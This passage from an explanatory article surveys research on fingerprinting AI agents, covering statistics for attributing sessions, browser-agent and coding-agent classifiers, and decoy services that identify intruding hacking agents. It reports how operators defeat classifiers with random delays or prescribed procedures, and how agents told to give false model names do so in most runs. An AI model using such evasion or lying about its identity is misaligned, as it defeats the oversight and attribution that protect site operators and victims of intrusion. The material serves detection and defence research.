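Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies across repeated sessions of the same source and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For two features, the formula reduces to

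*d*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²)

where *a* and *b* are the differences from the source's averages, each divided by that feature's standard deviation, and *r* is the correlation between the features. Suppose that an enrolled agent averages 20 reads and 5 tests per session, with standard deviations of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A session with 24 reads and 6 tests is one standard deviation above average on both, so *d*² is (2 − 1.6)/0.36, or about 1.1. A session with 24 reads and 4 tests has a *d*² of (2 + 1.6)/0.36, which is 10. Each feature is as far from its average as before, but the combination is one that this agent rarely produces.

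Covariance is hard to estimate from a few sessions. With 272 features, the matrix has 37,128 separate entries, and Wang and colleagues have only 15 enrolment samples for each model in a harness. Their method, LIDAR, therefore pools the variation within all the enrolled models into one shared matrix and shrinks the unreliable estimates towards a simpler pattern. However, some models are more consistent than others. In Yagubyan's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.3 different tool sequences per task, while the other five models averaged between 1.6 and 2.2. A shared matrix would presumably allow too much variation for a consistent model and too little for an erratic one. LIDAR partly compensates by also using the position of each enrolment sample relative to its model's average.

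The software then checks whether the closest source is close enough. LIDAR scores the best candidate on how well it fits and how far it is ahead of the others, and returns "unknown" if the combined score falls below a threshold. The file company has no enrolled candidates, but it could measure the distance between its two Monday sessions and scale that distance by how much known agents vary between sessions.

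### How evidence adds up

To get the odds that a particular agent produced a session, which neither measure gives directly, the software can calculate how much more likely each observed action is from one agent than from the other. In the earlier example, a read is 1.5 times as likely from agent A as from agent B, an edit is equally likely from both, and a test is half as likely from A. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios, measured in bits, are +0.585, 0 and −1. Adding one bit doubles the odds that A produced the session, and subtracting one halves them.

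If A really is the source, the average gain per step is

0.6 × 0.585 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.15 bits

This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is larger than the 0.039 bits found earlier because it compares A directly with B, whereas Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each agent with the average of the two. If both agents were equally likely at the start, reaching odds of 100 to 1 requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which takes about 44 independent steps.

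Forty-four steps is the average number needed. The total varies between sessions with a standard deviation of about 4 bits, so after 44 steps roughly one session in twenty from agent A would still point to agent B.

Real steps are also far from independent. An agent that decides to read through a folder may produce four reads in a row from that one decision. If every decision led to four identical steps, 44 steps would contain only 11 decisions. Those would give about 1.7 bits of evidence, or odds of about 3 to 1, but software that treated the steps as independent would still report 100 to 1.

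There is good evidence that an agent's steps depend on its earlier ones. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, a classifier that had seen GPT-4's previous actions predicted its next one correctly 57% of the time, against 20% for a baseline. If the steps were independent, knowing the earlier ones wouldn't help. Yagubyan found that when two runs of the same task diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. One early choice may therefore determine many later ones, in which case the later ones add little new evidence about which agent produced the log.

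A better calculation scores each action by how likely each agent was to take it given everything that came before. The third and fourth reads in a folder then count for very little. The calculation can also reveal differences that frequencies miss, such as when two agents run the same number of tests but only one tests after every edit. But there are far more possible histories than actions, so this method needs much more enrolment data.

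### Keeping the test honest

Leakage occurs when test sessions share something with the training sessions that they would not share in real use, and it can inflate a classifier's score. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found that shared tasks can have a large effect. They recorded seven browser agents and a group of people booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. A classifier using behavioural features had an F1 score of 0.999 when all three tasks were in both the training and the test data. When they trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights.

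The three tasks call for different actions, some of which the classifier had never seen, so the lower scores don't necessarily apply to every use. A website that only sells flights could train on flight bookings and reasonably expect the higher score. An investigator who must compare a theft with sessions from ordinary coding work should expect scores closer to the lower ones, or worse.

A fingerprint can also reflect the machine an agent runs on. Adding browser features, such as screen size and fonts, kept the F1 score on the unseen task above 0.93. But the researchers ran ChatGPT's Atlas browser only on macOS, and a classifier that used browser features alone mislabelled some other agents on macOS as Atlas. The same machines appeared in the training and test data even when the task was new, so the combined classifier may have been recognising some of the machines.

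Holding out individual tasks is a weaker test than holding out a whole kind of task. *Agent trajectories as programs* put all the sessions on a given task in either the training set or the test set, and accuracy changed by only 0.007. Its classifier was evidently not memorising particular tasks, though every task was a software repair from the same benchmark. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained and tested on separate questions, and got a macro F1 of 0.75 on one set of questions about Wikipedia. The score on that set fell to 0.41 when they trained the classifier on a different set of Wikipedia questions.

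The effect of time is harder to control. If researchers record one model when the server is quiet and another when it is busy, the classifier may learn to tell the models apart by the server's speed. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected their main data in about three days and did not repeat the collection, so we can't tell from their scores whether the fingerprints would last a month.

A sound split assigns whole sessions, rather than single steps, to training or testing, and keeps sessions that share a task, day or server on the same side. Every source should also run on every machine and attempt every task, so that the source can't be identified from the machine or the task. Choices such as the vocabulary and the scaling of features must be made using only the training data. Wang and colleagues follow several of these rules. They leave model names, response times and file paths out of the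 fingerprint, and they collect separate sessions for enrolment, for setting the threshold and for testing. They also count the six coding tasks together as one sample, because counting every tool call as a sample would make the evidence look much larger than it is.

The pairs of sessions used to train and test a linking method need the same care. If all the "same source" pairs in the training data come from a single evening and the "different source" pairs come from different evenings, the score may reflect whether two sessions were recorded on the same evening rather than whether they share a source. The file company's two incidents were a week apart, so a fair test of its method would use pairs of sessions recorded a week apart, including pairs from different operators running the same model in the same harness.

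## Can a website tell which model is driving a browser agent?

A website can often tell which of several known models is driving a browser agent if the site's operator has already recorded those models doing similar tasks in the same harness. The most direct evidence comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who ran 14 models in one harness so that the harness could not explain any differences between them. Their classifier did well under those conditions, but much worse on new tasks and no better than guessing on a new harness.

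### Fourteen models in one harness

Five of the models ran on outside companies' servers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini models and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. The researchers ran the other nine, which anyone can download, on their own machine. Each model attempted each of 1,050 tasks once. In 600 of them, the model had to answer questions using Wikipedia (300 from 2WikiMultiHop and 300 from FRAMES). The other 450 were shopping tasks on Amazon (300 from WebShop and 150 from DeepShop). The harness, Midscene.js, gave the model screenshots of the page and carried out its clicks, scrolling and typing. Every session began in a fresh browser, so no cookies could link it to an earlier one.

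Lugoloobi and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on half the tasks in each set and used about a quarter for the final test. Four of the classifiers used only the 41 summary numbers from each session, and the fifth, an LSTM neural network, also read the events in order. XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, had the highest macro F1 on every task set.

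| Classifier | 2WikiMultiHop | FRAMES | WebShop | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Lasso regression | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The score of up to 96% in the paper's abstract is the F1 score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. The top row of the table shows the averages over all 14 models. Random guessing would score about 0.07, so an agent's actions clearly carry a lot of information about its model, but the classifier still misidentified the model in roughly one session in four. Some of the best-known models were only moderately easy to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.66 and 0.75 depending on the task set, and GPT-5.4 between 0.68 and 0.92. The lowest score was 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash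 on WebShop.

A model's ability had little to do with how recognisable it was. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES test questions correctly, more than any other model, and was identified with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B finished only 10 of the 75 questions within the limit and got two right, yet it was identified with an F1 of 0.90. The correlation between accuracy and recognisability was 0.14, which is not statistically significant, though with 14 models only a strong correlation would have been significant.

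Most of the classifier's mistakes seem to have been between models from different families. When the researchers grouped the 14 models into ten families and trained the classifier to name the family, the average score rose only slightly, to between 0.75 and 0.81. It should have risen much more if the classifier had mostly been confusing models within the same family. Grouping did help with the two Qwen3-VL models, which scored 0.74 and 0.75 separately on WebShop and 0.91 as a family.

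The score also depends on the number of candidate models. With two models, macro F1 was about 0.97 on 2WikiMultiHop and 0.96 on WebShop. It fell steadily as the researchers added models and was still falling at 14. A public website could receive visits from many more models than that.

The website can guess the model before a session ends. Averaged over the four task sets, macro F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. An event is a single click, key press, scroll or page change, so typing one search could produce a dozen events, and 100 events may represent far fewer decisions. After 10 events, only two or three of the 14 models had an F1 of at least 0.5, so an agent that opens one page and leaves would be hard to identify.

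Enrolling the models took fairly little data and time. The classifier came close to the best score with fewer than a third of the training sessions, or about 50 per model in the larger task sets, and retraining it on all 14 models took about three seconds.

### A new task, site or harness

In all of these tests, the classifier had trained on the same kind of tasks it was tested on. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested classifiers on sessions that differed from their training sessions. The harness test used only six of the models, so guessing would score about 0.17.

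| What the classifier trained on | Models | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same task set | 14 | 0.73–0.79 |
| The other task set from the same site | 14 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both task sets from the same site | 14 | 0.71–0.81 |
| The other site | 14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| The same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 |
| The other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 0.74–0.81 |

The classifier's score fell by between a quarter and a half, to 0.41–0.56, when the agents did a new task on the same site. Training on both task sets restored the score, but the training data then included tasks from the same set as the test. One classifier can evidently cover two kinds of task at once, but the earlier drop suggests that it would do poorly on a third kind that it wasn't trained on.

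A classifier can recognise a model well on one set of questions but fail if it was trained on a different set. After training on FRAMES questions, XGBoost recognised Qwen3.5-27B on other FRAMES questions with an F1 of 0.97. After training on 2WikiMultiHop instead, its F1 for the same model on FRAMES was 0.02, although the website and the harness had not changed. The paper doesn't explain the drop. The classifier relies heavily on timing, so one possible cause is that the server ran the model at different speeds while the researchers collected the two sets. Seed-2.0-Lite was much easier to recognise across datasets, with an F1 of 0.70 in the same test and 0.91 when the classifier was trained on FRAMES and tested on 2WikiMultiHop.

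For the harness test, the researchers ran the six models in Browser Use as well as Midscene.js. Unlike Midscene.js, Browser Use gives the model text from the page's underlying code in addition to screenshots. A classifier trained on one harness was useless on the other. Some of its scores were below chance, probably because it assigned most of the unfamiliar sessions to a few models.

With 14 models and ten harnesses, enrolling every model in every harness would take 140 sets of recordings, preferably of tasks like those real visitors do on the site. The file company would find this difficult because it doesn't know which harness the intruder used, and recordings from other websites would probably help little.

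Operators can also change how their agents behave. Adding random delays between actions sharply lowered the score of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions, as did telling agents to follow a prescribed browsing procedure. With four models on WebShop, the prescribed procedure reduced macro F1 from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining on sessions that followed the procedure raised it to 0.955, and retraining on delayed sessions recovered most of the score lost to delays. But a website needs labelled sessions with the same change to retrain its classifier, and these are harder for it to get than for researchers who made the change themselves.

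The classifier was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data, including Seed-2.0-Lite. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random session from a model left out of training as less familiar than a random session from a known model. Chance is 0.5. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop.

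With these AUROC values, a website may still miss most sessions from unfamiliar models. Suppose the familiarity scores for known and unfamiliar models form two bell curves of equal width, and the website accepts wrongly flagging 5% of sessions from known models. It would then catch about 41% of sessions from an unfamiliar model at an AUROC of 0.84, and about 10% at 0.60.

### The model or its server?

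XGBoost relied most on the variability of the pauses between events, the average time between clicks and the delay before the first action. Pauses also depend on the server, so the classifier may be distinguishing servers as well as models.

The main experiment cannot separate these two explanations for the five models on outside servers, because the paper includes no test of the same model on a second company's machines. Seed-2.0-Lite, the source of the headline figure, is one of the five. This may not matter much to a website operator, since recognising the company that runs the model could still be useful. It matters more to an investigator comparing sessions from different weeks, because a change of server could look like a change of model.

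In the test of three downloadable models under two serving programs, macro F1 with all 41 features was 0.94 to 0.97 when the training data covered both programs, and 0.83 to 0.84 when it covered only the program not used in the test. Changing the serving program therefore lowered the score, but far less than changing the harness did. The earlier comparison of features showed that the actions alone also identified these models well above chance, so the classifier was not relying only on server speed. The test had only three candidates, so guessing would score 0.33.

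Timing can identify models very well when the server stays the same. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges between users and ten models. Using only the size, direction and timing of the data packets, a classifier correctly identified an average of 97.7% of each model's sessions (its balanced accuracy). All ten models ran on one machine, so hardware differences can't explain the result. However, the researchers note that the timings reflect the serving software and how it divides text into packets, as well as how fast the model generates text. A website couldn't use this method, because the packets travel between the user and the model's server.

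The server can affect what a model writes as well as how fast it writes. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) explain that different serving software and hardware introduce small numerical differences when running the same model. Some of these differences change the model's text, and the researchers used those changes to identify the software and the type of hardware. They sent the model prompts and studied its replies, which gave them much more information than a website has if it only records clicks. Still, their result means that removing the timing features may not remove every trace of the server.

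### Agent products

Two other studies got nearly perfect scores, but their classifiers identified agent products, most of which came with both a harness and a model. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria recorded 1,000 runs of each of seven products: ChatGPT's Atlas browser, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. This is the study in which behavioural features scored 0.999 on familiar tasks and between 0.63 and 0.80 on new ones.

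ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the usual shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern entered long text by inserting all but the last 20 characters at once, then typing the last 20 one by one. The researchers found this rule in Skyvern's source code, so Skyvern would presumably still follow it with a different model.

Some behaviours differed between harnesses even when the models came from the same developer. In the study by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, Claude for Chrome normally filled in text fields without pressing any keys, but typed when instructed to. In the study by Kang and colleagues, Claude operated a browser through Anthropic's computer-use tool and pressed roughly 40 to 70 keys per session. The version of Claude may have differed too, but the software that enters the text is the more obvious explanation.

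Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on the same seven pages. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a certain panel, and another delayed its response to a click. They also recorded 30 people doing the same tasks. Using behavioural features alone, they identified every agent and every person correctly. The F1 score was 0.85 for request timing, 0.79 for the headers a browser sends with its requests, and 0.74 for how the browser set up encrypted connections.

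The network signals could not reliably separate Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which sent almost identical headers and connection details. Neither kind of signal correctly identified Gemini even once. But network signals are available almost immediately, while behaviour takes time to accumulate. A classifier combining all the features had a macro F1 above 0.60 after only three requests. In the study by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, the score from behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes.

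The classifier's perfect behavioural score is weak evidence that a website can recognise models. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran the same model, yet the classifier never confused them, so it must have separated them by something other than the model. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each had a different model and a different harness, so the classifier could have used either to tell them apart.

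The particular pages also contributed to the score. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while AutoGen and Browser Use were the only agents to click the hidden button. The features included which pages an agent visited, so the classifier could have divided the six agents into these two groups without using any data on their clicks or typing.

Kang and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the same pages and instructions, so they did not test it on new tasks, where the other study's scores fell. Thirty runs per agent is also a small sample. If the classifier misidentified an agent 10% of the time, it would still have about a 4% chance of getting 30 independent runs right. More fundamentally, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier would treat two agents with identical systems and decision-making as the same one.

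### Telling agents from people

Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the website already knew its visitor was an agent. Detecting an agent seems much easier than identifying its model. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared the seven agent products they tested with 56 students doing the same tasks. The students moved the mouse continuously between clicks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. The students also typed more slowly and with more variation than any of the agents.

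However, detectors need examples of agent sessions in their training data. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate people from simulated bots, some of which imitated human behaviour. They then tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation program. One neural network labelled 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and included agent sessions in the training data, three kinds of classifier recognised every agent session in the test data in all ten repetitions.

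Two features were enough to find every agent without wrongly flagging any person or bot: how often the mouse produced movement events, and how much the length of a click varied. A person holds the button for a slightly different time on each click, whereas the length of Playwright's clicks hardly varies. The classifier also recognised all 524 sessions in which the researchers replayed real people's cursor movements to hide the agents.

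Choudhary and colleagues designed four features to detect a rhythm they expected from agents, a pause while the model runs followed by a burst of actions. All four turned out to be unnecessary, and the researchers concluded that their classifier was recognising the automation software. This helps explain why it can be easy to tell that a visitor is an agent but hard to tell which model it uses. All 14 models in Lugoloobi and colleagues' main experiment acted through the same automation software, Playwright, so they would all have shared whatever traces it leaves.

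The study has some weaknesses as a test of real traffic. Claude was the only model tested, and the researchers didn't test agents that control the browser by other means. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, whereas Claude did ordinary tasks such as filling in forms and reading articles. However, removing the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, made no difference to how well agents were detected.

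A high detection rate can be misleading. One classifier in the paper, which used only the straightness of the cursor's path, caught every agent because it labelled every visitor as an agent. Only a third of the sessions it flagged came from agents, the same share as if it had flagged sessions at random.

Xu and Li (2026) ran a smaller test in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They recorded 720 visits by twelve people, six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent, and used 40 features of the traffic and behaviour that a website can observe. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks that were not in their training data. That is much higher than the behavioural scores on new tasks in the study by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, but the classifiers only had to distinguish three categories, and every task involved shopping.

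A website that relies on a commercial service may do worse than these experiments suggest. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria turned on the free bot protection offered by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and sent all seven products to their test site. The protection fully blocked only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots and so had probably identified itself.

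## Can the steps of a coding or intruding agent reveal its model?

An agent's steps can often reveal its model if the investigator already has records of that model working in the same harness. Coding agents leave a fuller record than visitors to a website, usually including the commands they ran, the files they read and changed, and their own comments on the work. When researchers gave 24 models the same tasks in the same harness, they identified the right model more than 90% of the time. Studies of ordinary coding records report nearly as much accuracy, but in most of them the harness changed along with the model, so the classifier may have recognised the harness rather than the model. Intruding agents are harder to identify, because the victim sees only what reaches its own systems.

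### Giving every model the same tasks

For LIDAR, Wang and colleagues use three short coding tasks, each in two versions that differ in one detail.

| Task | First version | Second version | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that mishandles blank text | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt asks for a test run before finishing | Whether the agent checks its work |
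| Run the tests, then fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error | How the agent recovers from a failure |
| Tidy up usernames, including making them lower-case | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the original capitals | What the agent does when instructions and tests conflict |

The models behaved differently even on the simplest of these tasks. In one round of the blank-text task, with no mention of testing, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the program used the function, then found the tests and ran them, explaining its steps as it went.

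The 24 models came from eight families and included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. LIDAR picked the right model 91.4% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The best of three older methods, which all analyse the text of a model's replies, was right 67% to 81% of the time. The mini-swe-agent result is probably the fairest of LIDAR's three, because Wang and colleagues chose their features and settings using only the other two harnesses.

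The researchers tested LIDAR only on harnesses they had enrolled. They also fixed the generation settings separately for each model, according to what its provider allowed. LIDAR therefore recognises a configured model, and some of its accuracy may come from the settings.

The results were weaker when samples could come from a model outside the known set. For this test, Wang and colleagues enrolled 16 of the models, used four others to train a detector for unfamiliar models, and kept the last four for the final test. Depending on the harness, LIDAR correctly named and accepted 71% to 76% of the samples from enrolled models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from unfamiliar ones. These rates depend on how strict the detector is. With a different division of the data used to set it up, wrong acceptances fell to 2.5% and correct ones to 59%.

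The test was hard because every unfamiliar model had two close relatives among the enrolled ones, though training the detector on unfamiliar models from the same four families made it easier. The final test included only four unfamiliar models, so the error rate could be quite different for another model.

An investigator who sets the tasks can give every agent the same job, so the classifier can't mistake a difference between jobs for a difference between agents. The tasks can also include failures and conflicting instructions, where agents seem to differ most. An ordinary log may contain neither. When Wang and colleagues left out the task with conflicting instructions, average accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points, about twice as much as when they left out either of the other tasks.

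The paired versions help too. An agent that always tests its work and one that tests only on request behave the same way when the prompt asks for a test, so the difference shows only in the version without the request. Accuracy averaged 95.1% with both versions of every task, 87.9% with only the first versions and 90.6% with only the second, although some of the drop must come from having half as many sessions. An investigator who sets the tasks can also repeat them until there is enough data. Nine enrolment samples per model were nearly as good as fifteen.

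Correct identifications depended on many features. Wang and colleagues grouped related features and calculated how much each group contributed. The largest group typically supplied 10% to 12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. At least 58 of the 272 features describe what the agent wrote about its plans and results rather than the steps it took, so someone who could see only the commands would have less evidence.

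### Order and choice

Simple counts of an agent's steps can miss a lot. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told agents to copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a tool's input. Different model families split text into different pieces, so they tend to garble different strings. When the tool rejects the garbled input, the agent gets an error message and tries again. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to make each repair, given the previous repair.

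With 50 strings per identification, this method picked the right model out of six 96.0% of the time. A version that counted the repairs but ignored their order was right only 77.0% of the time. The repairs mattered most for models of the same family. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B split text the same way, so they made the same initial mistakes. The classifier could only guess between them until it also used the repairs, when it was right 93% of the time. The smaller model tended to make minor changes and get stuck in a loop, while the larger one more often found a systematic fix.

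All six models are now old, and they ran in one harness with fixed retry rules. Zhao and colleagues also searched for strings that GPT-4o copied correctly and the other five often did not. The method would probably need new strings for other models and new references for any harness that handles errors differently.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the harness by sending requests straight to the service that runs the model. Each request comes with several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and the researchers record which one the model picks. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compare the choices with those of a trusted copy of the model that the provider claims to be running.

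To decide whether a difference is too large to be chance, they mix the two sets of answers, split them at random 1,000 times, and measure the difference between the two halves each time. They report a mismatch if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. This is verification, so a mismatch does not identify the model that is actually running.

The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 small downloadable models, and it never found a difference when comparing a model with itself. It did equally well on nine OpenAI models. In a smaller test with 12 models, the researchers replaced every tool's name with a random one and could still tell every pair apart, so the models weren't just picking familiar brands.

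The models' preferences may differ only slightly despite the perfect score, because 1,000 answers from each model are enough to detect even a small difference. When the researchers asked only five times in each situation, or 100 times per model, the test separated just 66% of the pairs. An ordinary log would hardly ever contain even 100 comparable choices.

The method's main advantage is that it rarely flags an honest provider. Providers often add their own system prompts, which change the model's wording without changing the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried three such prompts on each of five models and compared each of the 15 combinations with the unmodified model. Their test wrongly reported a different model in one case, while two tests that compare text did so in 10 and 8 cases. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference between the methods is large.

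The one false alarm came from Gemma-3-1B, which changed the format of its tool calls when it had a longer prompt. A mismatch may therefore mean that the right model is running in a different configuration. The test also missed a real substitution when half of the requests still went to the genuine model.

### Habits of the model or of the harness?

Most coding sessions have already ended by the time anyone wants to identify the agent, so the investigator can't choose the tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* compares ten agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, using archived sessions from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs that agents try to fix. A classifier attributed sessions to the right agent 85.7% of the time. The paper gives the accuracy of random guessing as 11.1%, which implies that this test had nine candidates rather than ten.

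Part of this success comes from the harnesses. Three of the agents did not share a harness with any other agent: DeepSeek-R1 in DARS, Claude 3.5 in Agentless and DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless. The classifier could identify these three without learning anything about their models. Agentless is the clearest case because it follows a fixed procedure. It averaged 13.0 steps whether it succeeded or failed, and its actions had zero entropy.

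A rough calculation suggests that the models' own behaviour still carries a lot of information when the harness is the same. The paper lists 2,639 sessions from nine agents, excluding a distilled model that it analyses separately. Three agents had their own harnesses and supplied 900 of those sessions, while the other six models all ran in a harness called SWE-agent. If the classifier always recognised the first three, it would have to be right about 78% of the time on the other six to reach 85.7% overall. Guessing among six would be right 17% of the time.

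Even those six may not have run in exactly the same harness. The four older models each ran a test soon after an edit in 85% to 97% of their sessions, compared with 18% for Claude 3.7 and none for Claude 4. The older models seldom looked through the code before their first edit, while the two newer ones almost always did. The sessions come from public archives, and the paper names the harness only as SWE-agent, without a version. The models may really differ this much, but a new version of the harness with different tools or instructions could have produced the same split.

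Two of the older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were hard to tell apart, with F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.30. Those scores seem too low for an overall accuracy of 85.7%, so they probably come from a separate comparison. If the older models shared a version of the harness, the harness couldn't have helped to distinguish these two, which may be why they were so easily confused.

In the paper's data, changing the harness altered the log about as much as replacing the model with a newer one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.53 bits mentioned earlier is between Claude 3.5's runs in SWE-agent and its runs in Agentless, while models of the same family but different generations were 0.52 bits apart on average. Agentless is an extreme example, however. The closest pair, at 0.250 bits, was Claude 3.7 and a distilled model trained on its sessions, about half as far apart as other pairs.

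### Recognising products by their paperwork

The model and the harness are even harder to separate in commercial products, which combine the two. Many coding products submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. It has a title, a description and one or more commits (saved sets of changes), each with a short message. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier using 41 features of the messages, structure and code identified the product with an F1 score of 97.2%.

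That average weights each product by its number of pull requests, and 65% of them came from Codex. With equal weights, the average of the five scores would be about 0.89. Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests, had an F1 of 0.67.

By far the most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line. *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb's follow-up on the same pull requests, found that Codex's messages are very short. Ghaleb had at first taken the feature's importance to mean that Codex writes unusually detailed messages, but an importance score shows only that a feature helps to separate the products, not which of them has more of it.

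The follow-up also found that this feature partly measured signatures. Some products add a line with the product's name to each message, which turns a one-line message into a longer one. After Ghaleb removed these lines, the share of Copilot's messages with several lines fell from 55% to 2%, and Devin's from 84% to 28%.

For Claude Code, the signature made the test circular. The dataset's creators could recognise its pull requests only by a line crediting Claude as co-author, which appeared in all 458, so a classifier that read this line could reproduce the label. Ghaleb trained a classifier on the titles, descriptions and messages. Its F1 score for Claude Code was 0.72 with the signatures and other self-references included, and 0.45 with them removed.

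The other products were still easy to recognise. Removing every self-reference lowered the same classifier's weighted F1 only from 0.973 to 0.947. Adding other features, such as the number of files changed, raised it to 0.957, or 0.84 with each product weighted equally. On a more evenly balanced sample, a classifier that saw only the new code had an F1 of 0.59, and adding the code to the text and the other features didn't improve the result. These products apparently differ much more in how they describe changes than in how they write code.

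Much of what remains after this clean-up could still be formatting set by the product, although Ghaleb regards it as the agents' underlying behaviour. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with a commit called "Initial plan", and 84% linked to the problem they were meant to solve. Such regular habits look like fixed steps or standing instructions. Neither study ran one model in two products, or two models in one product, so we can't tell from them how much of the fingerprint would survive a change of model.

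A project that wants to enforce a ban on a particular product doesn't need to know which model the product uses, as long as the product's habits stay the same. Those habits seem to drift a little. When Ghaleb trained a classifier on the first 70% of the pull requests by date and tested it on the rest, the macro-averaged F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75, even though the full set covered only about seven months. *AgenTag* can also flag products it was not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.84.

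### Identifying an intruder

The file company could not use any of these methods unchanged, because it can't set the intruder programming tasks and the intruder left no commit messages. But a defender can prepare decoys in advance. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built several decoy services and had 15 models attack them, mostly in three general-purpose harnesses. To reach what looked like valuable credentials, an agent had to go through ordinary-looking procedures, some of which included a question about which model it was or required a written justification.

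On the two decoys that collected both kinds of evidence, the researchers identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time. Most of that accuracy came from the model names the agents gave. About a third of the runs included at least one false name, usually a placeholder or a model no longer in service, but agents gave the real name so often that a simple rule for choosing among the names was right 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the decoy.

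Using wording alone, the classifier identified the right model 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 7% by guessing. Some models were much easier to recognise than others, with the classifier right 81% of the time for Grok 4.6 and 21% for GLM-5.3.

Identifying an agent by its wording seems to be less affected by a change of harness than identifying it by its steps. When Pasquini and colleagues left the intruder's harness out of the training data, accuracy fell from 45% to 41% on one decoy and from 54% to 51% on the other. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' browser experiment, a classifier based on clicks and timing did no better than guessing after the same kind of change. This is probably because the harness determines how an agent clicks but has little influence on how it writes.

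Wording also remains useful when agents hide their names. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs. Identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by wording fell only from 81% to 77%. Both wording scores are much higher than in the main experiment, probably because every attack in this test had the same goal and the classifier already had samples of the same models pursuing it. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested LIDAR on six models. Hiding the model's identity made no difference to LIDAR's accuracy in OpenCode and lowered it from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent.

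In a separate experiment, Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify the harness. They studied the code of about twenty harnesses and wrote rules based on how each one processes tool output, handles slow commands and schedules several commands at once. Without any training data, the rules identified the right harness in 92% of attacks by four harnesses. The evidence was firm in 44% of the attacks. In another 47%, the rules reached the right answer from weaker signs that could also have come from the model. One of the four harnesses, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the model may have contributed to its result.

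An investigator who identified the harness would know which references to use for the model, but no experiment has yet combined the two steps in this way.

The researchers have also put a few decoys on the open internet. In one attack, they identified the intruder as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although they had no samples of either. Their wording classifier can only identify models it has samples of, so the agent presumably gave its own name, and nobody has confirmed that it was true.

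In the experiment closest to the file company's situation, Pasquini and colleagues' system, Trace, identified a model's family using only the commands that a hacking agent typed on a decoy computer. It was right in 98% of sessions, but it had only seven models to choose from, each from a different family, and they all attacked the same target under the same conditions. The file company could collect comparable reference data by running known models against a copy of its own service, but it would still have to guess the intruder's harness and instructions.

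### How the experiments differ

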